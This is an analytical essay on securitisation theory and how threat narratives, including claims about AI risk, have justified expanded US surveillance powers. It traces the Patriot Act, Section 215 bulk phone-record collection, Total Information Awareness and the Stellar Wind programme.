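# Securitisation of AI risk: how threat narratives have been used to justify expanded state surveillance powers

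## What securitisation means and how to recognise it

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies measures outside normal politics. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the Bush administration told Congress that more attacks were likely and that investigators needed new tools to stop them. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the attacks, and the government later relied on one part of it, Section 215, to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of wrongdoing. The danger was real, but that does not settle whether collecting those records was justified.

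The term comes from international relations. Danish scholar Ole Wæver and British scholar Barry Buzan developed the idea with colleagues in Copenhagen from the late 1980s, and other scholars came to call the group the Copenhagen School. Researchers have since applied the idea to migration, health and the environment, and more recently to artificial intelligence.

### The parts of a threat claim

The standard statement of the theory is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Analysts who use it look for an actor, a threat, a referent object, an audience and an exceptional measure. The actor, usually a government or one of its agencies, claims that the threat endangers the survival of the referent object. This object is traditionally the state or the nation, though a speaker can also name an economy, a culture or humanity. The actor needs the acceptance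 of an audience, such as a legislature, a court or the public, and wants an exceptional measure that ordinary rules would forbid or delay. In 2001 the administration was the actor, terrorism the threat, the nation the referent object and Congress the audience that mattered most. The measure was new search and surveillance powers.

An attempt at securitisation is only a securitising move until the audience accepts it. The 1998 text sets a demanding test for acceptance. The argument must lead an audience to "tolerate violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed" (quoted in Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009, *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*).

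Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also placed public issues on a scale with three categories. The state leaves issues in the first category alone. Governments debate, fund and legislate on the second, politicised issues, in the usual way. Officials handle the third, securitised issues, quickly and sometimes in breach of normal legal and social rules. Hansen and Nissenbaum found the first category nearly empty, since states regulate almost everything, and redefined it as issues that attract little political or media attention and that specialists settle by consensus. The new definition is useful here because it covers much of surveillance policy, such as how long an agency keeps a record or which databases an officer may search.

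### Security as an act of speech

Some statements perform an action, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise". In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver applied this idea from the philosophy of language to security. An official who calls a development a matter of national security is claiming a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it. Wæver thought that only elites speaking from an official position can really make this claim. He cited Thomas Hobbes, who held that the sovereign must keep the peace and also judges what that requires. Power holders can therefore use the claim for their own ends, and Wæver saw no easy way to prevent this.

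The word "security" has this force because of its history in war. A state that loses its sovereignty can no longer decide anything else, so states put threats to sovereignty first and stop weighing trade-offs as they usually would. Wæver argued that speakers can extend this logic to trade, migration or technology, provided they can make survival seem to be at stake.

Security claims can also fail. For decades, the communist governments of Eastern Europe treated ordinary contact with the West as a security matter, backed by the police and, in the last resort, Soviet tanks. In the crisis of 1989, nobody in the ruling circles wanted to step forward and call for order. Wæver interprets the collapse as a speech act that stopped working. He treats the possibility of failure as inherent in a security claim, because the speaker risks their authority by making it.

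On this account, a threat does not have to exist to be securitised. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) begins with how George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein held weapons of mass destruction ready for use. Inspectors later found no such stockpile, but the move still counts as a successful securitisation, as it would have if the claim had been true. Conversely, a grave danger may go unsecuritised because nobody with standing speaks up, or because the audience is unconcerned.

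Some scholars strictly avoid judging how serious a threat really is. Buzan coined "hypersecuritisation" for a tendency to exaggerate threats and overreact to them. Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped exaggeration from the definition because calling a threat exaggerated assumes that someone knows its true size. Their approach is reasonable for studying rhetoric, but a handicap when judging whether a surveillance power was warranted. Judging that requires evidence about the threat from other sources, such as court records, inspectors' reports or declassified assessments.

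### Knowing when an audience has accepted

The most persistent complaint about the theory is that it gives analysts little help in recognising when an audience has accepted a threat claim, even though this acceptance is what turns a move into a securitisation. The 1998 book requires only that a claim gain enough "resonance" to make it possible to justify emergency measures. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka collect criticisms on this point from several scholars, and note that Wæver too has conceded that the concept of the audience needs a better definition. Without one, the reasoning can become circular. An analyst may see a new power, infer that some audience must have accepted the threat, and then use that acceptance to explain the power.

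One reply, from Nicole Jackson's work on trafficking in Central Asia, treats a policy change as the sign of acceptance. But policies change by degrees, and the circularity remains. Mark Salter proposed dividing the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations. This is more realistic, but it doesn't settle which audience counts. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka suggest looking for the "enabling audience", whoever can actually empower the actor to proceed. They pair this with Paul Roe's distinction between moral support and a formal mandate. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough for him to proceed.

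Defining the audience as those who can authorise a measure works fairly well for surveillance powers. Legislatures record their votes on statutes and judges approve warrants, so an observer can establish acceptance without guessing at the public mood. The definition works much less well for secret programmes, where the audience may be a few officials or a closed court and the public has no chance to refuse.

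Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist who has done much to revise the theory, also emphasised context. In the Copenhagen version, the utterance itself reshapes the situation. Balzacq argued that circumstances independently affect who can speak credibly about security and how listeners respond, and that a speaker has to fit the claim to what the audience has already experienced. A request for wider wiretapping that fails in a quiet year may pass almost unchanged a month after a bombing. This makes the theory more plausible but less neat. As the critic Matt McDonald argued, the Copenhagen scholars probably cannot maintain both that speech creates security problems by its own power and that an audience negotiates over them.

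### Powers that grow without an emergency

A second group of scholars thinks that focusing on speeches misses most of what happens. The Paris School, whose best-known members include Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, studies the people who do security work for a living: police, border guards, intelligence officers, and the companies that supply and store their data. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), a joint statement of the approach that Bigo co-wrote, describes security as the product of routines, know-how and equipment as much as of words. Nobody needs to have planned the result, because officials follow habits learned on the job, compete with rival agencies for budgets and standing, and carry methods from one task to the next.

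The mechanism is easiest to see in databases. Balzacq studied the systems European Union agencies use to exchange information, and found that linking them extended the reach of security work and turned some of the staff who used them into security professionals. This did not require a minister to declare an emergency. Tugba Basaran made a similar argument about law, showing that governments used ordinary legislation to create the waiting zones inside airports, which look like exceptional spaces. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka conclude from her work that exceptional measures cannot be the test of whether securitisation has occurred, which removes one of the five parts of the original definition.

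Huysmans, in *What's in an act?* (2011), uses the phrase "little security nothings" for the banal practices and devices that have largely replaced the dramatic speech in this process. If a power is introduced through a software upgrade or a data-sharing agreement, opponents have no moment at which to object. Bigo, writing in the journal *Foucault Studies*, describes how this can lead authorities to compile lists of "persons of interest" by category of suspicion and widen the categories until they include everyone.

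The Paris scholars also explain why temporary measures tend to stay. Balzacq and colleagues argue that when a government puts soldiers on domestic counter-terrorism duty, it reorganises the professions involved and leaves no earlier arrangement to return to. They also claim that police and military work have merged less because of changes in crime and violence than because of struggles between bureaucracies. This is harder to accept as a general rule. Agencies compete, but they also respond to attacks, and only the record of a particular case can show which mattered more. The approach is also weak at detecting failure, because routine practices have no clear point at which they fail. An analyst can observe a legislature rejecting a bill, but a practice that never spread is nearly invisible, so researchers who use this approach will tend to find expansion wherever they look.

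Most recent work draws on both schools, which seems right for surveillance because a speech may make possible a power that later grows through procurement and habit.

### What cyber security added

Securitisation theory's founders misjudged its first serious test on a digital technology. In 1998 Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde mentioned the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an attempted securitisation but set the case aside because they saw no cascading effects on other security issues. Within a decade the United States had a national strategy for cyberspace and NATO was backing a cyber defence centre. Hansen and Nissenbaum argued that cyber security had become its own field, with three distinguishing features.

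Hansen and Nissenbaum identify three features of the way cyber threats are securitised. The first, hypersecuritisation, relies on scenarios in which one failure sets off many others almost at once, through power, banking and transport. No disaster on that scale has yet occurred, so critics can call the scenarios far-fetched, but they cannot show that one will never happen, and ignoring the risk looks very dangerous. The second is an appeal to everyday experience. Anyone who has had a credit card number stolen finds the larger story easier to believe. Official campaigns that enlist users as partners also treat them as liabilities whose careless habits endanger everyone. The third, technification, presents an issue as one that only technical experts can settle, which makes the claim seem neutral and takes the decision out of political debate.

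Their main case is Estonia. In the spring of 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, attackers flooded the websites of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks until they went down. Estonian officials spoke of a national security situation, and one called it a kind of terrorism. Western newspapers called it the "first war in cyberspace". NATO did not accept that it was an armed attack. Nobody could trace the operation to the Russian state, and the attackers had not penetrated the systems that run electricity or traffic. The strongest version of the claim, that this was war, failed but still led to new institutions. Within about a year, NATO had adopted a cyber defence policy and supported a new centre in Tallinn.

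These features apply readily to AI, where speakers also warn of unprecedented catastrophes and few listeners can check the technical claims.

### Threat language and risk language

Officials can treat something as dangerous without naming an enemy, so several scholars separate threat language from risk language, and both from normal politics. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) sets out a version of this distinction adapted from Mark Rhinard and colleagues. Threat language describes direct harm to something valued, usually from an identifiable adversary, and justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm, and justifies precautions and safety margins. In normal politics, speakers treat the matter as one good among others and bargain over it.

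The theft of an advanced AI model can be described in threat language ("A foreign intelligence service is stealing our models and we must stop it") or in risk language ("Weak security at AI companies could let a dangerous model leak, so they should meet a standard"). A legislator who asks whether the standard is worth its cost to small firms is doing normal politics.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who applied the scheme to American statements about AI, prefer the language of risk because they expect it to produce more durable and cooperative policy. They may be right about regulation in general, but risk language, though calmer, can support broader surveillance powers with no obvious end date. A threat comes from a particular adversary and, at least in principle, ends when that adversary is beaten. A risk is diffuse and permanent, so the natural response is to continuously monitor everyone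 who might contribute to it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves treat "monitoring" as one of the terms that mark the risk pattern.

The choice of referent object, the thing said to be under threat, also matters. Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritisation in 2009 for threat claims made on behalf of humanity or the whole international order, which organise many smaller claims beneath them. In the standard example, the Cold War, each bloc presented its local quarrels as part of a struggle over the fate of the world. Warnings that AI could endanger the human species have this form, but warnings that a rival state will win an AI race do not. The two conflict, because the first calls for states to cooperate while the second gives each of them a reason to hold back. A government can use either to argue for more monitoring, though the people monitored would differ.

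### Whether securitisation is ever justified

Wæver thought scholars had wrongly assumed that security is a good to maximise, when a society with no security problem does not talk about security at all. His slogan was "less security, more politics", and his model was détente, the easing of East–West relations from the 1960s. West German leaders accepted the existing borders and regimes for the time being, which removed some of the eastern governments' excuses for treating every contact as subversion. Wæver credits this with softening those systems before 1989, though not with bringing them down. The 1998 book presents the same preference as a general rule, calling desecuritisation, the return of an issue to ordinary political bargaining, the best long-run option. Hansen and Nissenbaum warn that handing an issue from generals to engineers may make it less heated but does not return it to politics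 unless the public can contest the decisions. Their warning applies with some force to AI.

Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, thinks this preference is too sweeping. In *The Morality of Security* (2019) she adapts just war theory to ask when securitisation is morally permissible. She argues that it may begin only if an existential threat objectively exists, the thing under threat deserves protection, and the actor sincerely means to protect it. The expected good must also outweigh the expected harm, and securitisation must have a reasonable chance of succeeding compared with less drastic options. The exceptional measures should address only that threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights, and they must end when the threat has passed.

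Wæver and Floyd disagree about whether anyone can judge independently that a threat is real. Wæver held that attempts to define security independently of what elites declare have all failed. Floyd holds that evidence can settle the matter well enough to act on. Floyd's position is stronger, at least for judging surveillance powers after the fact, because investigators often establish what a plot amounted to and whether a programme helped to stop it. Her criteria also make it possible to conclude that a threat was genuine but the response excessive, a distinction that a blanket preference for desecuritisation tends to blur. They are much harder to apply at the moment of decision, when the agency asking for the power usually holds most of the evidence. It is also hard to say which threats are "existential". A bombing can kill many people without endangering the survival of a state, so whether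 the term fits depends a good deal on what the speaker says is at stake.

### Five questions for any case

These debates suggest five questions to put to any surveillance power that a government has justified by a threat.

1. Who made the claim? An agency that will operate the new power has an interest in it, which is a reason to check the claim and no proof that it is false. Where nobody made a public claim, the question becomes who built or extended the system.

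2. What did they say was in danger? "The nation", "children" and "humanity" each make some objections harder to voice than others. It also helps to note whether the speaker named an enemy or described a risk.

3. What power did they seek? The answer lies in the legal text or the technical design: whose information, how long the agency keeps it, and for what purposes officials may search it. Existing law is the baseline, since agencies sometimes ask for what they could already do with a warrant.

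4. What did the evidence later show? This takes two separate findings, one on how serious the threat was and one on whether the power did anything about it.

5. What limited the power? A court may have narrowed it, a legislature may have let it expire, or a company may have refused to cooperate. Some limits exist only on paper, so it matters whether the agency changed what it did.

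## The Patriot Act, bulk phone records and Total Information Awareness

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in New York, in Pennsylvania and at the Pentagon. The Senate had passed it by 98 to 1 and the House of Representatives by 357 to 66. The threat was evident, but members of Congress largely took on trust the administration's claim that investigators needed these particular powers, many of which officials had been requesting since well before the attacks.

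### Powers that Congress had refused

In July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, and ten days later a bomb went off at the Atlanta Olympics. The Clinton White House asked Congress for roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect to any telephone they use, and for emergency taps of up to 48 hours without a court order. It also wanted federal agents to have routine access to business records such as phone bills, hotel registrations and car rentals. The National Rifle Association and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) signed a letter against the plan. According to NACDL's *Coalition Protests Dangerous Anti-Terrorism Proposals* (1996), a statement by the defence lawyers' association that helped draft the letter, Congress had rejected the same proposals that April, only a year after the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people. In August, according to the privacy group EPIC, House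 members removed the wiretapping provisions from an aviation security and antiterrorism bill after protests, and the House then passed it.

The coalition also complained that nobody had shown either incident to be terrorism. Later findings supported this for Flight 800, whose crash investigators attributed to a fuel tank explosion, but not for Atlanta, where the bomber was an anti-abortion extremist.

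Two years later Congress granted a narrow version of the records power. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism measures, describes its terms in the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The FBI could ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance applications in secret, for records from four kinds of business: common carriers (such as airlines), hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. It had to give specific facts that gave reason to believe the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act removed both limits. The FBI could now seek "any tangible things" from any business, about anyone, if it wanted them for an authorised terrorism or espionage investigation.

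In *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*, Wong (2005) traced how the Justice Department produced a draft so quickly. On the afternoon of the attacks, Bush told Attorney General John Ashcroft to make sure nothing like them could happen again. Ashcroft gave the job to Viet Dinh, an assistant attorney general, who asked agents and prosecutors around the country what they needed. Dinh's team compiled about fifty proposals, most of which had been made before in some form. Several, including roving wiretaps and access to customer information from telephone and internet companies, came directly from the 1996 legislation.

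Supporters could fairly say that Congress already knew these ideas and did not need months to study them, though opponents could reply that Congress had studied and rejected them. Wong notes that the opponents were somewhat inconsistent, since they attacked the powers both as radically new and as previously rejected. Still, the history supports Balzacq's view that circumstances help decide which security claims an audience accepts. The arguments for roving wiretaps were much the same in 2001 as in 1996, but refusing them had become far riskier politically.

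### What members had time to read

The Senate first acted on 13 September, when it added an anti-terrorism package to a spending bill. Wong found that senators received the text half an hour before the debate and debated it for about half an hour. This haste was less reckless because nearly half of the provisions had already passed the Senate in an earlier bill. Still, Patrick Leahy, the Judiciary Committee's chair, protested that no committee had held hearings on the package.

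Ashcroft sent Congress the administration's much larger bill on 19 September and wanted it passed within the week. At a hearing on 24 September he warned that each day under the old statutes gave terrorists "a competitive advantage". Members of both parties on the House Judiciary Committee refused to rush, and in October the committee amended the bill and approved it unanimously. House leaders then replaced the committee's version overnight with one close to the Senate's. A New York law professor complained in History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005) that most House Democrats received a copy only shortly before they voted. Senate leaders limited debate to four hours and allowed three amendments, all from Russ Feingold, who cast the Senate's only vote against the final law.

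The professor was answering Rudolph Giuliani, the mayor of New York at the time of the attacks, who had described six weeks of intense scrutiny. Both were partly right, because a few negotiators worked on the text for weeks while most of the people who voted on it barely saw it. The problem was not new in 2001. A senator from Vermont said in the Congressional Record for the 1996 antiterrorism act that he doubted even five colleagues had read the final text.

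### The expiry dates

Congress obtained an important concession that sixteen sections of the surveillance title would expire on 31 December 2005 unless it renewed them. The temporary powers listed in the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* include wiretapping in terrorism and computer fraud cases, sharing wiretap information with intelligence agencies, and roving wiretaps in intelligence cases. Section 215 was also temporary. Other powers had no expiry date, including the power to search a home without telling the occupant until later.

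As the deadline approached, the Department of Justice argued that it was vital to make all sixteen sections permanent. Much of the public argument over Section 215 concerned library and bookshop records. Nojeim and Edgar (2005), testifying for the ACLU, said the government could obtain these records without suspecting the reader of anything. In March 2006 Congress made fourteen of the sections permanent and gave new expiry dates to Section 215 and the roving intelligence wiretaps. According to *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society*, the administration had supplied almost none of the concrete details members of Congress needed to judge how the powers had worked.

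The most important missing detail was that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, already had most Americans' phone records. It had been collecting them since late 2001 under a secret presidential order.

### How "relevant" came to cover everyone

The legal route from that order to Section 215 began with internet data. In 2004 the government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve bulk collection of internet metadata under a different statute, which also required the information to be "relevant" to an investigation. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the request. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, she accepted that only a very small percentage of the data would bear directly on terrorism, but held that all of it was relevant because analysts needed it to find that small part. However, she limited collection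 to channels that were relatively likely to carry messages of interest.

In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was intercepting some international calls and emails without warrants. The article did not mention that the agency was also collecting phone records in bulk, but reporters at *USA Today* were investigating this. The phone companies had been supplying the records without a court order, and they became nervous and wanted more legal protection. Government lawyers therefore started looking for a statute that would let a judge compel the companies to hand the records over.

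While Congress was still debating the renewal of Section 215, the executive branch chose it as the legal basis for collecting nearly everyone's phone records. The law that Bush signed in March 2006 tightened the section by requiring applications to state facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Nobody in the public debate mentioned that the executive branch was about to use that clause to justify bulk collection.

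The government applied for the order on 23 May 2006. Its lawyers acknowledged that a substantial portion of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists, but argued that all of them were relevant because metadata analysis works only if the agency has the data in bulk. They said that terrorists' calls were somewhere among the billions, and that storing everything now would let the agency search for them later. The next day Judge Malcolm Howard signed a ten-page order with no opinion explaining it. The order required the companies to send the NSA their new call records every day for about ninety days, and the court went on renewing it. Collection continued without a pause while its legal basis changed. No judge of the court wrote an opinion justifying the phone programme under Section 215 until August 2013, two months after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had exposed it.

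The 2006 application also did not address several legal problems. The statute provided for records to go to the FBI, but these went to the NSA. It did not clearly allow a court to order the production of records that did not yet exist. A separate privacy law barred phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, and a Section 215 order was not one of them. The lawyers also relied heavily on the 2004 decision without discussing the narrower design of the internet programme.

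In January 2014 a majority of the Board concluded that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the bulk collection of phone records. Courts interpret relevance broadly. If investigators suspect a doctor of fraud, they can demand large numbers of the doctor's files, knowing that many will prove useless. But in each precedent the government cited, the facts connected the records to the inquiry. Here the only connection was that terrorists use telephones. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the government's reading reasonable, and more than a dozen judges of the surveillance court had accepted it. The majority had the better argument, because if data counts as relevant whenever a search tool needs it, the relevance requirement no longer excludes anything. A federal appeals court in New York reached much the same conclusion in May 2015.

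The court's rules for using the records were stricter than its rule for collecting them, but the NSA did not follow them for more than two years. Analysts could search only for numbers that officials reasonably suspected were linked to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department learned that an automated "alert list" was checking incoming records against nearly 18,000 numbers, of which officials had approved fewer than 2,000 under that standard. The NSA said it had thought the rule covered only "archived" data. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity". The NSA's director conceded that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design. For about six months, Walton required analysts to get the court's permission for each number. He then restored the programme with more detailed conditions. The Board found no evidence of deliberate abuse.

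### Three steps from one telephone

Analysts used the records for "contact chaining". They began with a suspected number, called the seed, and retrieved every number in contact with it, then every number in contact with those, and then one step further. Suppose that each number has 100 contacts and that none of them overlap:

- First step: 100 numbers.
- Second step: 100 × 100 = 10,000 numbers.
- Third step: 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 numbers.

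One seed therefore reaches 1,010,100 other numbers. The analyst can see the complete call records of the seed and of everyone within two steps, about 10,000 numbers. The third-step numbers appear in those records as contacts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did the same calculation with 75 contacts per number and reached over 420,000 numbers at the third step. The NSA searched for about 300 seeds in 2012. On the Board's assumption, those searches would have covered more than 120 million numbers. With 100 contacts each, they would have covered 300 million, close to the population of the United States.

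These are upper limits for a given number of contacts. Friends tend to share friends, so real chains overlap and reach fewer people. Businesses increase the reach, because a pizza shop or an airline connects thousands of strangers, although the NSA could remove such high-volume numbers. Removing the third step, as President Barack Obama ordered in January 2014, cuts the reach of the same seed by 99 per cent, to 10,100 numbers.

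After 2012, records within three steps of an approved seed number could go into a second database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose without meeting the suspicion test that applied to seed numbers, and the court's orders did not require a log of those searches.

### Testing the claim of 54 plots

After Snowden's disclosures, officials defended the NSA's programmes as effective. Obama said they had averted "at least 50 threats", as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA snooping didn't make America much safer, report says*. The number soon settled at 54, with officials and lawmakers repeating that the programmes had prevented up to that many acts of terrorism (Common Dreams, 2014).

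The intelligence agencies claimed less in their own list, which contained 54 "counterterrorism events" in which either Section 215 or Section 702, the law covering foreigners' communications, had "contributed to a success story". Only 12 involved phone records. In October 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, agreed under questioning from Leahy that the 54 were not all plots and that only 13 were connected to the United States.

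The Board, which had access to classified files, examined those twelve cases and sorted them by what the phone records had contributed. A case could fall into more than one category.

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US link | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Supplied leads quickly when time was short | 4 |
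| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt an attack | 0 |

The best-known case was a real and advanced plot to bomb the New York subway. In September 2009 Najibullah Zazi drove from Colorado to New York intending to carry it out. The NSA had found him by monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, whom he had asked for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI then followed his car across the country. Phone records contributed one previously unknown number belonging to an accomplice, Adis Medunjanin, whom the FBI already suspected and did not arrest until January 2010. Officials also cited an early plan to attack the New York Stock Exchange and the investigation of David Headley, who helped organise the 2008 Mumbai attacks. In both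 cases, the records only repeated what the FBI had learned by other means.

The phone records programme's one arguable discovery was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego resident. In 2007 the NSA noticed an indirect link between Moalin's number and one in Somalia that it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI had investigated Moalin years earlier and dropped the case, and his number was already connected to other open inquiries. In 2013 a jury convicted Moalin and three other men of sending money to al-Shabaab. Prosecutors charged none of them with planning an attack. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2020 but ruled that the bulk collection had broken the law. It also said that the classified record did not support the impression officials had given of the programme's role in the case.

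Officials also argued that the programme could have prevented the 2001 attacks. Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000, and the NSA listened to the calls without knowing where they came from. But the agency knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for records of calls to that number alone. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had an American visa and failed to tell the FBI. The Board regarded this as a failure to share information that the government already held.

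The defenders' strongest remaining argument was that the programme was like fire insurance, worth having even if it had not yet been needed. Intelligence is cumulative, and the Board accepted that a tool could be useful without stopping an attack on its own. However, the programme had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the Times Square car bomb of 2010. That is a poor performance after seven years for a programme that required everyone's phone records.

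*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, a study of public records by Cahall, Bergen and Schneider published by the think tank New America, supported the same conclusion. It examined 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism offences since 2001. Most of the investigations began with informants, tips from local communities or targeted intelligence. SC Magazine reported that NSA surveillance of all kinds prompted 7.5 per cent of them and that bulk phone records played a notable role in 1.8 per cent. That is about four people, probably Moalin and the three men convicted with him.

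A critic at Lawfare, a national security law site, called the study "fatally flawed". It does have limits, because a sample of people charged in the United States is weak evidence about plots abroad, and prosecutors do not always disclose how an investigation began. These limits weaken its conclusions on foreign surveillance more than those on domestic phone records, since the Board had the classified evidence on phone records and found almost nothing more.

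### The replacement and its end

Section 215 came up for renewal again in spring 2015, soon after the appeals court in New York had ruled against bulk collection. The Senate missed the deadline, the section lapsed for a day, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June. The act banned bulk collection under Section 215 and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA now needed a court order for each search term and could obtain records only within two steps of contact from that term. The act also provided for independent lawyers to argue before the surveillance court in cases that raised new legal questions.

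The new programme was much narrower in law, but it still collected records on a great many people. The NSA received 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates, according to figures cited in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's second report, in 2020. The 2018 records covered more than 19 million different phone numbers. FCW, a trade publication, attributed that year's collection to just 11 targets. The watchdog group POGO more cautiously noted that orders from late 2017, a year with 40 targets, may have carried over, which would make the average at least 484,313 numbers per target.

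To reach 484,313 numbers in two steps, each number would need nearly 700 contacts, far more than the 100 assumed above. Robocalls and business lines probably explain much of the difference. Even so, a two-step limit protects fewer people than it appears to.

The programme produced little new intelligence. The Board put its cost at more than $100 million over three years, during which the NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports from the records. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI looked into one lead and took no further action, and it opened a foreign intelligence investigation based on the other. Phone companies also kept sending the NSA records it had no authority to receive. The agency tried to correct the errors, but they recurred. In 2018 it deleted everything it had collected under the programme since 2015, and it suspended the programme in early 2019.

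The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to renew the authority permanently. Congress extended it from December 2019 to 15 March 2020, but the two chambers then failed to agree on a wider bill, and it lapsed along with the rest of Section 215 and the roving intelligence wiretaps. Investigations already under way could continue under the old rules. In new ones, the FBI could again request records only from the four kinds of business listed in the 1998 law.

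### Why Total Information Awareness failed

Total Information Awareness began in 2002, while the NSA was already gathering phone records in secret. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted to build tools that could search many government and commercial databases at once for patterns that might precede an attack. The data could include travel, purchases, medical records and communications. The project was openly announced research, and no agency yet depended on it.

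DARPA presented Total Information Awareness badly. It put John Poindexter in charge, a former national security adviser whose Iran–Contra convictions had been overturned on appeal. The office's logo showed an eye on top of a pyramid, looking out over the globe. In November 2002 the newspaper columnist William Safire warned readers that the government would compile a file on each of them. Computer scientists objected that the programme would not work. Suppose a system examines 300 million people, including 3,000 terrorists, and classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It would catch 2,970 terrorists but also flag about three million innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be right.

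Early in 2003 Congress adopted a proposal by Senator Ron Wyden that barred use of the system against Americans without specific approval and required a report on it. DARPA changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the project's name. In July, senators discovered that Poindexter's office was also planning an online market in which traders could bet on events such as assassinations. The Pentagon cancelled the market within a day, Poindexter resigned, and in September Congress ended the project's funding and closed the office.

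The political scientist Mark Salter used Total Information Awareness as a case study in a 2011 essay on securitising moves that fail. Salter separated acceptance of a threat from acceptance of the proposed solution and from the grant of new powers. In 2003 Congress had no doubt that terrorism was a grave danger but still rejected the project, which shows that even a very frightened audience can refuse a proposed solution. The case also fits Salter's division of the audience into different groups, since Poindexter's proposal had to persuade newspaper readers, legislators and computer scientists, and it struggled with all three. The phone programme, by contrast, needed approval from a judge who heard only the government's side. Secrecy probably accounts for much of the difference in outcome, though the phone programme was also already running, which made stopping it look riskier than declining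 to start something new.

The defeat was also only partial. The 2003 spending law made an exception for counter-terrorism "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" described in a classified annex. Agencies could use them only for military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the main components had moved to a research office at the NSA's headquarters under new names. The prototype meant to integrate the project's tools became "Basketball", and Genoa II, a set of tools to help analysts anticipate attacks, became "Topsail".

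Harris's evidence shows that money, contractors and software survived, but not that anyone later built the vast database of Americans' transactions that Safire had feared. Wyden asked intelligence chiefs at a Senate hearing that same month whether parts of the project had continued elsewhere. General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the previous year, offered to answer in closed session.

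## Section 702: from a secret programme to the lapse of 2026

On 4 October 2001, three weeks before he signed the Patriot Act, President Bush authorised a secret NSA programme code-named Stellar Wind. Under it the agency collected phone records and internet metadata in bulk and intercepted the content of calls and emails without warrants. The NSA eventually moved the phone records collection under Section 215. The warrantless interception led to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law that generally requires a court order for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States.

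### A fresh threat assessment every 45 days

The inspectors general of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described the programme in their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Shortly after the 11 September attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney asked, through CIA director George Tenet, whether the NSA could do more. Michael Hayden, then the NSA's director, replied that it could not under existing law. Tenet then asked what Hayden could do with greater authority.

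The government could have tried to change the law. According to the classified version of the inspectors general's report, which the government later released in part, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA in September 2001 for help drafting an amendment to FISA. The agency's top lawyer wrote to the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, to ask whether the idea had merit. The investigators found no record of a reply. Cheney's counsel, David Addington, drafted a presidential order instead. Its title described surveillance "during a Limited Period", but Bush signed 43 such orders, about one every 45 days, until December 2006.

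Each renewal relied on a new memorandum about the terrorist threat. CIA analysts wrote the first memorandums without knowing their purpose. Tenet's chief of staff then added a closing paragraph, which he recalled first receiving from either Gonzales or Addington. It stated that terrorists had the ability and intention to attack inside the United States and recommended that the president authorise the surveillance. CIA lawyers reviewed each draft and, if its case for renewal was not compelling, asked the analysts for more threat information or revisions. No CIA director declined to sign. Justice Department lawyers then used the memorandum to decide whether the danger was still great enough to make warrantless searches "reasonable" under the Fourth Amendment.

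In 2003 a new counter-terrorism centre took over drafting the threat assessments. Its staff told investigators that the danger described in the assessments was sobering and "scary", and that people involved in the programme came to call the documents the "scary memos". The staff also understood that a memo identifying a threat to the country would probably lead to the programme's renewal.

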